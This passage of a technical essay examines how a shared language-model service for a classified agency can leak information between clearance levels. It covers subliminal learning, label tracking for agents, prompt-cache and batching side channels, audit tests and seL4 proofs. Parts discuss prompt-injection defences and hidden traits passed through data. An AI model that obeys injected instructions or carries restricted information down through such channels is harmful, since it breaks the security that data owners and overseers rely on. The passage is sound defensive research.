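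Distillation reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students memorised less than half as much training data as models fine-tuned in the standard way. But *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students had memorised as many tokens as their teacher for 11.35 per cent of the samples.

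Deleting sensitive records from the student's training data may not be enough either. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher network on points with random labels, which it could only memorise. They then trained students on the teacher's probabilities for 60 per cent of the points. The students labelled about half of the other 40 per cent correctly, although they had never seen those points. Students trained on the labels alone got about 30 per cent right, no better than guessing among three labels. These networks were tiny, but the teacher's probabilities for permitted records clearly carried information about the missing ones.

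The agency could give the student only the teacher's words and withhold the probabilities. That isn't clearly safer, because *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* reports that this kind of distillation passed on 2.7 times as many examples specific to the teacher.

Words can also carry a tendency that a reviewer cannot see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in these steps:

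1. Tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except such numbers and the separators between them.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student what its favourite animal is.

Although the student had trained only on numbers, it sometimes named the teacher's animal. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

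They consider the effect fragile. In the same test it fell to 12.9 per cent when they removed the standard instructions that preceded every training example. It was weak when the LoRA adapter was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, though it can pass between different models if the set of questions is broad enough. An agency could easily create the conditions for the effect by accident, since it might well use one base model, LoRA adapters and the same standard instructions throughout.

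Reading the training data more closely is unlikely to solve the problem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) presents evidence that the signal depends on fine details of the teacher's weights and activations that have no meaning of their own. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a wider family of such effects, in which human readers and language model judges find little trace of the bias in the data.

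These experiments transferred preferences, not the contents of documents, so they don't show that a student could recover a Top Secret report from harmless text. But a model's wariness of a shipping company is something like a preference, and the Secret analyst could infer from that wariness alone that a restricted report exists.

A reviewer can therefore certify the text but not the student. The developers can test the student, but only with the questions they think of. The owners of the restricted data have the authority to accept the risk, but they need evidence to decide. Every owner whose reports trained the teacher would have to agree.

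A differentially private method for producing the training text could bound the influence of restricted data on that text. The bound would also cover any student trained on the text, including the student's hidden tendencies, however many questions it later answers. PATE uses a student in this way for classification. The agency would need a bound that covers whole domains, not just single records. SubMix offers a bound for whole parts of the data, but Segal and colleagues point out that it needs many models to make that bound meaningful, which makes the system slower and less accurate.

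## Leaks between levels while the model is running

Correctly isolated weights contain only information that the Secret analyst may read. But a running service also receives restricted information through users' questions, retrieved documents and the results of its tools. The isolation proof doesn't cover this information, because it compares training sets. Goguen and Meseguer's original definition covers everything that enters the system through users' commands, including this information.

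### What the service writes

An assistant writes to more places than the user's screen, and each of them can carry Secret text to someone without a Secret clearance:

| What the service writes | How Secret text can travel down | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The analyst continues a Secret conversation in an Unclassified session | Storing the conversation under the highest label it reached |
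| Long-term memory | The assistant notes that she is tracking the Marta and recalls this in an Unclassified session | A separate memory for each label |
| Logs | A technician without a clearance reads the prompts in an error log | Labelling each log entry like its session |
| Tool calls | The assistant types the ship's name into a public search engine | Checking the label before every call |
| Training data from sessions | Developers fine-tune a shared model on past conversations | Training only modules whose label dominates the session's |

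Developers can easily overlook training on sessions because they often think of session ratings as feedback rather than data. Even a thumbs-up on a Secret answer depends on that answer, so the rating is also Secret. If developers use the ratings to tune the base model, they break the isolation proof for every adapter built on it.

### A session that rises to Secret

Suppose an analyst cleared for Secret starts a session at the Unclassified level. The software keeps a label for the session and raises it to the join whenever the session reads something with a higher label:

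| Step | Session label afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She asks about a ship's schedule | Unclassified | Allowed |
| The assistant emails a port office at an Unclassified address | Unclassified | Allowed |
| It retrieves a Secret report on the ship | Secret | Allowed, since she is cleared for it |
| It tries to email the port office again | Secret | Refused |
| It saves a summary in a Secret folder | Secret | Allowed |

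The second email may contain nothing secret, but the software must keep the report's label on it because the model computed every word from an input that included the report. Deleting the report from the input afterwards doesn't lower the label, because the conversation still contains replies the assistant wrote after reading it. She can start a new Unclassified session or ask an authorised reviewer to release the draft.

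The refusal can itself leak information. If the assistant normally emails the port office every day, a day without an email suggests that it has read something Secret. To avoid this, the analyst can choose the session's level before she asks anything, and the software can block retrieval of anything above that level.

### How labels accumulate

An assistant with a long memory makes the problem worse. Suppose it reads a Secret/{A} report on Monday, a Secret/{B} report on Tuesday and a Top Secret report on Wednesday. By Thursday its memory is labeled Top Secret/{A,B}, and it can write only to the few people cleared for all of that, even if Thursday's question involves nothing classified. Security researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries the label "everything" and the labels no longer distinguish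 anything. Older multilevel operating systems had the same problem. Their engineers often exempted the overloaded components from the rules, which left a large amount of trusted code to verify.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates label creep in groups of agents. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email program. The simulation generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and counted how many introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. It did not run any language models.

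The share of affected calls depended on how the agents were connected. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, sending messages through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points over direct connections, because the central agent picked up the labels of everything it passed on. Spreading a task over more agents reduced the share, but 20 fully connected agents have 190 links to monitor, compared with 10 for five agents. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also reduced the share. But sensitive labels still spread even in the best layout, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need declassification. They count affected calls rather than failed tasks, so the simulation doesn't show how much work a real organisation would lose.

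Another remedy is to drop the labels of inputs that didn't influence the output. *Sightline* (2026) reports that its method removed half of the unnecessary labels for an agent based on a small model, with an episode miss rate of 3.9 per cent. That rate may be acceptable for office email but not for Top Secret reports. The method also leaks in the same way as dropping the label of an expert with a small weight, because a missing label reveals something about the report.

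### Enforcing the rules outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce these rules without relying on the model's judgment. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) applies the Bell-LaPadula rules to an assistant gateway, the program that connects a user's messages to models and tools. The gateway is a modified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and its labels can also restrict release to particular groups.

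The strict version also runs models only on local hardware, allows network connections only to approved addresses, and loads only extensions signed by a trusted party. The assistant therefore couldn't email the port office unless the agency had approved the mail server. A scanner searches outgoing text for classification markings and personal data, but Metere treats it as a backstop because it can't recognise a paraphrase.

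The network guard runs inside the gateway's own program, so an extension could get around it by starting a separate program that makes the connection. Metere therefore tells organisations with classified data to add controls in the operating system. The gateway passed all 356 of its tests, including 95 simulated attacks, but Metere doesn't report how many everyday tasks users could still complete.

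A shared service would need more than this, because Metere assumes a single user who holds the highest clearance the organisation requires. The gateway therefore mainly has to stop information from leaving. Metere leaves it to the organisation to connect clearances to logins, encrypt stored sessions and arrange transfers between levels. The gateway also records every exchange with the model in one audit log. If users with different clearances shared the gateway, the log's label would have to be the join of all their labels.

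### Keeping documents out of the conversation

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which reduces label creep by hiding documents from the model that plans the task. Its confidentiality labels list who may read each piece of information. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a text based on both. Before the agent sends anything, FIDES checks that every recipient is on the list. This check would stop the draft that revealed Project X's revenue to Bob through a meeting date, because Bob may not read the revenue figure.

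A simple agent adds every document it reads to the conversation, so the whole conversation takes the join. FIDES works differently:

1. A tool returns a document with a higher label than the conversation.
2. The software stores the document under a name, such as `report_1`, and shows the planning model only the name.
3. The planning model can ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise `report_1`. The software stores the summary under another name, with the join of the labels involved.
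4. When the planning model asks to send the summary to someone, the software checks the summary's own label.

In the analyst's session, the conversation would stay Unclassified even after the assistant retrieved the Secret report. The assistant could still email the port office about the schedule, and the software would block only emails containing the report or its summary.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from a document to choose the next step. FIDES can limit the second model's reply to yes or no, which releases at most one bit. The organisation can decide whether to allow this small declassification, but the bits add up if the agent makes many queries.

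Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, a weaker guarantee than noninterference. It covers restricted data that the agent copies or processes into an output, but not the agent's choice of actions. For example, suppose the assistant reloads a public web page only if the Secret report mentions a certain port. The page's address is public, so the check passes, but the site's owner can see whether the visit took place. Costa and colleagues chose the weaker property because noninterference would forbid almost any visible action after a tool had read restricted data, which they consider too restrictive. They also leave response times out of their model.

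### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it, with the averages calculated from the four columns:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
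| Simple agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES with checks completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an agent without protection. Most of this loss occurred before the software enforced any policy, because GPT-4o often misused the stored names. That part should shrink with better models, since the share of travel tasks completed rose from 41 to 68 per cent with OpenAI's o1. The rest is harder to recover because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

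These figures are only a rough guide to how much enforcing confidentiality would limit a system. The experiment hid documents because they were untrusted and might contain an attacker's instructions, not because they were secret. An agency where most documents are Secret and most recipients are cleared to read them would see fewer refusals than one that constantly writes to outsiders.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also separates planning from reading. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes its interpreter, which tracks which data each value came from and checks the policy at every tool call. The plan is a program in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's features, such as error handling, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

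Later designs aim to strengthen the guarantee or reduce the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports leaks in CaMeL's defences and offers an interpreter with a formal proof. Its agent could complete realistic banking tasks, but the developers had to relax the rules explicitly for some kinds of task. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents a system that completed roughly twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies in force. Since the two systems have similar aims, this gap suggests that much of the early loss came from particular designs.

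### Prompt caches

Tracking labels controls what the assistant writes, but users of a shared server can also affect one another without exchanging messages. The prompt cache is the best-measured example. While a model reads a prompt, the server stores intermediate results for each token. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those results and starts answering sooner. When all users share the cache, a fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

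In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. They compared how quickly each service responded to prompts that another user had just sent and to new random prompts. They detected caching at eight services and found that seven of these shared the cache among all customers. At least five services made changes after Gu and colleagues informed them, so the figures describe 2024, not current practice.

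A separate cache for each user removes this leak. A separate cache for each organisation would not be enough for the agency, because its Secret and Top Secret users belong to the same organisation. The agency could instead keep a cache for each label. Letting a Top Secret session reuse results from the Unclassified cache could still leak information, even though the session only reads down. Many caches keep recently used entries for longer, so an Unclassified user might notice that an old prompt was still fast.

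The stored results also depend on the weights that produced them. If the server computed them with a Top Secret adapter loaded and reused them for the Secret analyst, that adapter would influence her answer directly. The server must therefore reuse stored results only when both the text and the loaded adapters match.

Reusing cached results can also change a model's output. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines cases in which this happens even when no other request is running. Rounding causes the difference, and it also makes requests in the same batch affect one another.

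### Batches and shared experts

Servers process requests from several users together because this makes better use of the hardware. In exact arithmetic, each user would get the same result as if she were alone. Computers round, however, so the order of a sum matters. With about seven digits of precision,

```
(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000  =  0
(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1  =  1
```

The differences in a language model are usually tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and the rest of the answer follows from that token. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the number and length of the other requests can change how the server divides up its sums. The analyst's answer may therefore depend on who else is using the service, even if the software always picks the most likely token.

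This violates noninterference, but probably reveals little. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker might infer a provider's hardware, batch size or load. Load can still matter to an intelligence agency, since a sudden rise in Top Secret activity at night suggests an operation.

Developers can remove the effect by making the order of each sum independent of the batch. The serving program SGLang offers this as an option. *LLM-42* (2026) considers this approach a poor fit for live services, partly because one request that needs exact repeatability makes the whole batch run in the slower mode. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding each batch to a fixed size with dummy entries during generation. It also gives every request its own random numbers, which matters here for the same reason that each adapter's training run needs its own seed.

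Mixture-of-experts models can have a larger version of this problem. Some servers limit how many tokens each expert handles in one batch. Suppose the limit is four, and the analyst's question sends three tokens to an expert that everyone may use. If a Top Secret request in the same batch has already sent it two, only two of hers fit, and the third skips that expert. This can change her answer far more than rounding does. The agency can avoid this problem by removing the limit, giving each request its own limit, or batching only requests with the same label.

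None of these repairs hides how long a request waits in the queue. To hide that, the agency would have to reserve a fixed share of the hardware for each level, even when no one was using it.

### Separate deployments

The agency could try to find and close each channel in a shared server, or it could give each level its own server. American classified networks mostly use separate equipment, with Secret data on one military network, SIPRNet, and Top Secret data on another, JWICS. From the mid-1980s, American rules also limited the range of levels that one system could handle, and in general no system could handle both Unclassified and Top Secret data. Someone could easily defeat this limit by accident by connecting a system approved for Unclassified through Secret data with one approved for Secret through Top Secret, because the pair would cover the full range.

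Information can still move up between separate networks through a data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. The Top Secret service can receive every Unclassified and Secret report and adapter this way, and nothing it does can affect the services below. Reliable transfer requires the sender to know that the data arrived, so the US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump sends acknowledgements back. It stores data in between and randomises their timing so that the acknowledgements reveal little. Anything that has to move down goes through an approved transfer device or a human reviewer.

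Separate deployments need more hardware. If one copy of the model needs eight processors, three levels need 24, and the Top Secret ones may stand idle for much of the day. Someone also has to copy every new report from the lower levels to the higher ones. Separate networks don't enforce compartments, so within each network the agency would still need separate adapters, caches and batches for each compartment, or would have to trust a shared server to keep the compartments apart.

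### One run for each level

The same idea can work within a single task. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) run a program once for each security level. Each run receives only the inputs at or below its level, with default values in place of the others, and can produce output only at that level.

Suppose the analyst begins an Unclassified session with the request "Read the file on this ship, then email the port office to ask when it arrives." The software starts two copies of the assistant:

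| Run | What it reads | What it can write |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | Her request and Unclassified documents, with a blank in place of the Secret report | The email to the port office |
| Secret | Her request and all the documents, including the Secret report | Her screen and Secret folders |

The port office gets an email from a run that never received the report, so the email can't depend on the report. The software doesn't have to block the email or work out where each word came from, and the Unclassified run's label never rises.

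If an ordinary run of the assistant would have sent a harmless email anyway, the port office receives the same email, as long as both runs use the same random numbers. If the email would have drawn on the report, the software silently replaces it with a different one. The Secret run might then tell her that it asked about a delay when the email that was sent didn't mention one, so she should see the sent version. Anything she types after reading the Secret answer also needs a label. Before the Unclassified run can receive it, she has to vouch that it contains nothing from the report.

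Running the copies one after another multiplies the time by roughly the number of levels, while running them together takes more memory. Devriese and Piessens found that some JavaScript programs even ran faster, because one copy could work while another waited for data. A language model keeps its processors busy much of the time, so it would probably gain less. The timing channel is closed only if a lower-level copy never waits for a higher-level one.

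Compartments increase the computation further. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) explains that the runs have to cover combinations of the labels in the input. A task that reads from five separate compartments could therefore need 32 runs, one for every subset. A method that needs less computation and has the same benefits may not exist. *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) proves that any mechanism that is fully secure and leaves harmless programs unchanged is equivalent to one based on multiple runs, apart from a polynomial difference in running time. Label tracking needs less computation because it does not leave all harmless programs unchanged, and it therefore refuses some harmless emails.

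The agency rarely needs a run for every label. If the analyst only wants an answer on her own screen, one run at her session's level is enough. The software needs a second run only when the task also sends output to someone with a lower clearance, and it must keep that run's cache and batches separate from the Secret run's.

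## Testing whether the isolation holds

Suppose a supplier sells the agency a system with a separate adapter for each security domain and claims that it satisfies noninterference. The agency has to ask three questions about this claim:

- Is the design sound? The isolation proof shows that it is, provided that its conditions hold.
- Does the code implement the design? Suppose the server keeps recently used adapters in memory under their file names, and the Secret and Top Secret domains each have a file called `shipping`. After a Top Secret user asks about a ship, the Secret analyst may get an answer from the Top Secret adapter.
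- Does the running service leak? Correct code still runs on hardware that other users share, so response times can carry information.

Testers can't find the mistake with the file names through a proof about the design, or detect a timing leak by reading only the answers.

### What the relevant-response proof checks

Jayaraman and colleagues offer a proof for their three designs, Activate, Merge and Union. They say a domain affects a parameter if fine-tuning on that domain's data changed it. They call a response relevant if it meets their definition of correct access control, which requires it to use only parameters that the user's own domains affect or that belong to no domain.

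The proof follows the software through two stages:

1. During training, the software sends each batch of records only to the adapter for its domain or combination of domains. No other domain affects that adapter.
2. When a user asks a question, the software looks up the user's domains and loads only the matching adapters. The response is therefore relevant.

Both steps describe what the code is supposed to do. The proof also assumes that the surrounding system identifies each user's domains correctly and that users can't change them. An auditor still has to check whether the code sends every batch and every question to the right adapter.

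The proof also assumes that restricted records don't influence the choice of training settings. Such influence would not count as "affecting" an adapter in the proof's sense. Jayaraman and colleagues tried several learning rates and warm-up lengths, then used the best values for all their adapters. If the agency chose settings this way using text from every domain, every response would still be relevant, but noninterference would fail. The proof further requires that the base model's parameters belong to no domain. The agency therefore needs a record of which files each training run used and how the developers chose its settings.

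### The audit game and its two scores

To test an implementation, Jayaraman and colleagues describe a game between an auditor and the system. Unlike an ordinary user, the auditor may log in with access to any set of domains. The auditor does the following:

1. Log in with access to domain A, ask a question based on A's data, and record the response.
2. Log in with access to domain B but not A, and ask the same question.
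3. Score how well each response fits A's data, and take the difference.
4. Pass the system if the difference reaches a chosen threshold.

They propose two ways of scoring. The Utility Gap Index measures the quality lost with the wrong adapter. If U is a measure of quality, such as the share of exactly correct answers, then

```
gap(A, B)  =  | U(A's questions, A's adapter) − U(A's questions, B's adapter) |
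```

The index averages the absolute value of this gap over all ordered pairs of domains, so it also rises if the wrong adapter gives better answers.

The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference. In the experiments, the software loads A's adapter, and the auditor tries to separate records used to train it from records used to train B's. Five attacks do this in different ways:

- Loss: a low loss counts as a sign that the adapter trained on the record.
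- Zlib: the attack divides the loss by the record's compressed size, because repetitive text is easy to predict anyway.
- Min-K: the attack looks only at the tokens that the model found least likely, here the lowest 10 per cent.
- Min-K++: the attack also adjusts each token's score for the probabilities of the other tokens that could have come next.
- Reference: the attack subtracts the loss of the base model without any adapter.

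The usual summary is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random A record ranks above a random B record. A high score indicates a leak in an ordinary privacy test, but here it counts as success because the adapter should have learned its own domain's records and not the other domain's.

### Results with one domain per user

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five data sets. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five attacks. The last column is the share of A's records that an attack on Llama identified when it wrongly picked 1 per cent of B's.

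| Data set | Domains | Area under curve, Llama | Area under curve, Mistral | Identified at 1% false alarms, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 3 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 77–99% |
| GPQA | 3 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 45–100% |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 | 78–81% |
| RCV1 | 4 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 71–97% |
| PubMedQA | 10 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 | 10–98% |

The utility gaps were much smaller. SimpleQA had the largest, up to about 0.50 for exact answers. Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 on that measure enough to infer that access control works. On PubMedQA, the gap was close to zero on every measure they used.

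For comparison, the researchers trained a single adapter on all domains and put a phrase such as "use domain 1" before each question. With this adapter, the utility gap was near zero on every data set, and distinguishability was between 0.50 and 0.59. An auditor could therefore use a low distinguishability score to detect software that gave everyone the same adapter.

### Why the scores disagree on PubMedQA

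Jayaraman and colleagues made the ten PubMedQA domains by grouping similar articles from one medical collection, and the domains don't correspond to departments or projects. Every adapter learned to answer the same kind of question from the same kind of article, so the wrong adapter did about as well as the right one.

A membership attack can still tell the adapters apart because it uses probabilities, which reveal much smaller changes than answer quality does. Suppose an adapter makes every token in one of its own 200-token records 5 per cent more likely. Its answers may not change, but the whole record becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

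The attacks' scores varied so much because the adapters had memorised little. For Llama, the loss on PubMedQA training articles was only 0.36 lower than on new ones, compared with 0.83 to 1.49 for the other data sets. With such a small difference, the Loss attack cannot reliably separate training articles from new ones that are easy to predict, and it scored 0.81. The Reference attack corrects for difficulty and scored 1.00. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that distinguishability is the better of the two scores, though they acknowledge that it is only as good as the best available attack. Their preference seems right if the auditor wants to know which adapter the software loaded.

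### What a perfect score can miss

A high score shows that two adapters differ, but restricted records can leak all the same. Suppose an auditor tests A's adapter on 1,000 A records and 1,000 B records, and someone had misfiled five of the B records in A's training data. If the attack can't tell those five from A records but separates all the others perfectly, the area under the curve is

```
(0.995 × 1) + (0.005 × 0.5)  =  0.9975
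```

To two decimal places, that is 1.00, even though users cleared only for A may be able to extract five B reports.

The Reference attack can also hide a contaminated base model. If the base model has memorised a B report, its loss on the report is low with or without A's adapter. The difference between the two losses is then close to zero, so the attack classifies the report as unseen. The score stays high even though every user has access to the model that memorised it.

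A low score does not prove a leak either, because two departments that write nearly identical reports would have nearly identical adapters even if the software kept them completely separate.

The audit game keeps the data fixed and changes the user. Noninterference concerns what happens to one user when the restricted data changes, so a direct test has to change the data.

### Replacing the restricted data

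To test the Secret analyst's access, the agency can build the system twice:

1. Make a second copy of the archive with the same permitted records but different restricted ones.
2. Repeat every step that uses the agency's data on both copies, with the same random seeds. This includes choosing the settings, training the adapters and building the search index.
3. Log in to both systems with the analyst's access policy and ask the same questions.
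4. Compare everything she could observe, including the next-token probabilities, error messages and lists of sources.

Comparing probabilities is much more sensitive than comparing words. If the probability of "north" changes from 0.500 to 0.501, comparing the probabilities once reveals the change, whereas someone counting sampled answers would need about 2.7 million to be reasonably sure of it. The test should use the probabilities even if the product never displays them.

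One replacement is not enough, because different leaks respond to different changes:

| Change to the restricted data | Example of a leak it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Different text of the same length | A gate trained on restricted reports |
| Ten times as much text | Training runs that draw from one random number generator |
| Text on a distant subject | Clusters that include restricted domains |
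| A new restricted domain | An error message that confirms a project's name |

Retraining adapters is quick enough to make this test practical. In experiments by Jayaraman and colleagues, one pass over a data set took between a few minutes and a couple of hours on eight processors, and they made five passes. But an agency that bought its base model can't repeat the original training, so the test can't reveal agency documents that the developer had already collected.

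### Rounding and repeatability

Rounding affects training as well as live requests, so two training runs can differ even with identical data and seeds. A tiny difference in one gradient can grow over thousands of training steps. If the two systems assign "north" probabilities of 0.600 and 0.601, the auditor can't tell whether restricted data or rounding caused the difference.

The auditor can best detect leaks by training on the same hardware each time, with software that fixes the order of every sum, although this slows training. The auditor first builds the system twice from the same archive to confirm that the results match exactly. If changing the restricted data then causes any difference, however small, the system fails the test. The auditor could instead train several times on each copy of the archive and check whether results differ more between copies than within them. This can detect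 a large leak, but variation between runs hides smaller ones.

Repeatable training also lets the auditor compare files. The Secret adapter and every other file that the process serving the analyst reads must be the same, bit for bit, whichever restricted data the agency used. Matching files are stronger evidence than matching answers, because a deterministic program that reads identical files gives identical probabilities for any given question, not just the ones the auditor tried. But someone still has to show that the program reads nothing else.

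The auditor also can't find leaks between live requests by examining files. To look for them, the auditor can ask the analyst's questions once on a quiet server and again while Top Secret users keep it busy, then compare probabilities and response times.

### Planted marker records

An auditor can also plant invented records in the restricted domains, each with a unique marker such as "Reserve berth 7Q-4471", and then search for the markers in answers to users without access. This test needs no second archive, and it works on the live service, where it can also reveal leaks through logs, saved conversations and retrieved documents. If each domain has its own marker, the marker identifies which domain leaked. The invented text should be harmless, so that finding it discloses no real secret.

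The auditor must check that a user with access can obtain the marker. Otherwise, its absence from other users' answers may only mean that no adapter learned it. A more sensitive test compares the marker's probability with those of 999 similar markers that the auditor made up but never planted. If the isolation holds, the planted marker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ranking first for a user without access.

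Markers are good at detecting copying but poor at detecting influence. For example, they wouldn't show that the assistant has become warier of a shipping company. They can also miss secrets that many records share. The random phrases in DOMBA missed such secrets because each phrase belonged to a single access level.

### Why passing the tests is not a proof

An auditor can't test every possible question, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ questions of 20 tokens. Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 questions at random from the service's records and finds no difference between the two systems. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.03 per cent of such questions reveal a difference. But an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. If the code loads the wrong adapter only when a question contains a certain project name, the sample may miss the fault,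 and an attacker could trigger it with one question that contains the name.

The same applies to the restricted data, because noninterference must hold for every possible replacement and the auditor can try only a few. To cover all cases, someone has to reason about the code itself.

### The proof for seL4

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for the 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and processor time. A computer program checked every step of the proof.

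In their account, the kernel divides a computer into partitions, and a policy states which partitions may send information to which others. The property they proved is called nonleakage. Take two possible states of the computer, s and t, and a partition p:

```
if    s and t agree on the scheduler, on p, and on every
      partition that may send information to p within n steps
then  p has the same contents n steps after s as n steps after t
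```

This holds for every n. Murray and colleagues had to prove it only for a single step of each kind, because if no single step leaks, no sequence of steps of any length does.

Murray and colleagues built on an earlier proof that the C code does only what a simpler specification allows. They proved nonleakage for the specification, and it then followed for the code. Unexplained variation was a problem here too, because if a specification lets the kernel choose freely between two visible results, a faulty kernel could choose according to a secret and still satisfy the specification. They therefore removed all the free choices that users could observe. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, in addition to the 25 person-years spent on the earlier proof.

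The work exposed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so one partition could tell whether another still held one. Murray and colleagues avoided this by requiring a spare copy of every permission that crosses between partitions, stored where no partition can delete it. They also had to turn off all interrupts except the timer's.

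### What the seL4 proof leaves out

Nonleakage protects the contents of other partitions, but it doesn't hide that they exist or how long their fixed turns on the processor last. The proof also doesn't cover finer timing differences, such as those caused by shared memory caches. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* adds that the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must work correctly. The original proof also assumed that the compiler worked correctly, but for some processors a separate tool now checks the compiler's output.

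The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, but that developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code. They still run hundreds of tests after every change. Although this is the project's own account, it suggests that an agency should concentrate its tests on whatever a proof excludes.

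*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an unfinished proof that seL4 can prevent timing leaks through caches and similar hardware. The system must either divide each piece of this hardware between partitions or clear it at every switch and wait until a fixed time. It can divide the larger caches, but it has to clear the small caches and buffers inside each processor core. The Intel-type and Arm processors that Sison's group examined lacked some of the instructions needed for this clearing, but an experimental RISC-V processor now has them.

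### Which parts of a model service a proof could cover

A proof about a model service wouldn't require interpreting the network's parameters. Murray and colleagues assume that all software running on the seL4 kernel is malicious and working together to leak information. The agency could therefore put the network for each label in its own partition and treat it as an untrusted program. It would then need to prove only that the partition receives nothing but permitted adapters, documents and requests. seL4 also supports one-way sharing, so the Secret partition could read an Unclassified adapter without being able to send anything back.

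| Part of the service | Could a similar proof cover it? |
|---|---|
| Comparing labels with clearances | Yes, because the code can be small and deterministic |
| Loading adapters and filtering documents | Yes, if this code is separate from the rest of the service |
| The network's calculations | Only their inputs and outputs need control |
| Graphics processors | Not under seL4's current assumptions |
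| Response times | Not yet |
| The labels on reports | No, because people decide what is secret |

Graphics processors, on which large models usually run, are the largest obstacle because they read and write memory directly. The seL4 proof assumes either that no device does this or that such devices behave correctly. Special hardware can restrict which memory a device reaches, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel yet accounts for this hardware. The original proof is also limited to computers with one processor core.

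Developers also could not simply add a proof of the service's code to the existing one. Sison explains that programmers rely on the kernel's manual to know what each request to the kernel does, but nobody has yet proved that all of those descriptions are correct. For example, when a program asks to wait for a message, the proof must account for everything other programs do before the message arrives. His group has almost finished the proofs for some cases of this kind.

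For now, the agency could give each label its own graphics processors and use a separate machine with a verified kernel to check permissions and pass requests to those processors. The proof would cover the kernel, but the agency would still have to verify the permission checks and test the machines that run the models.
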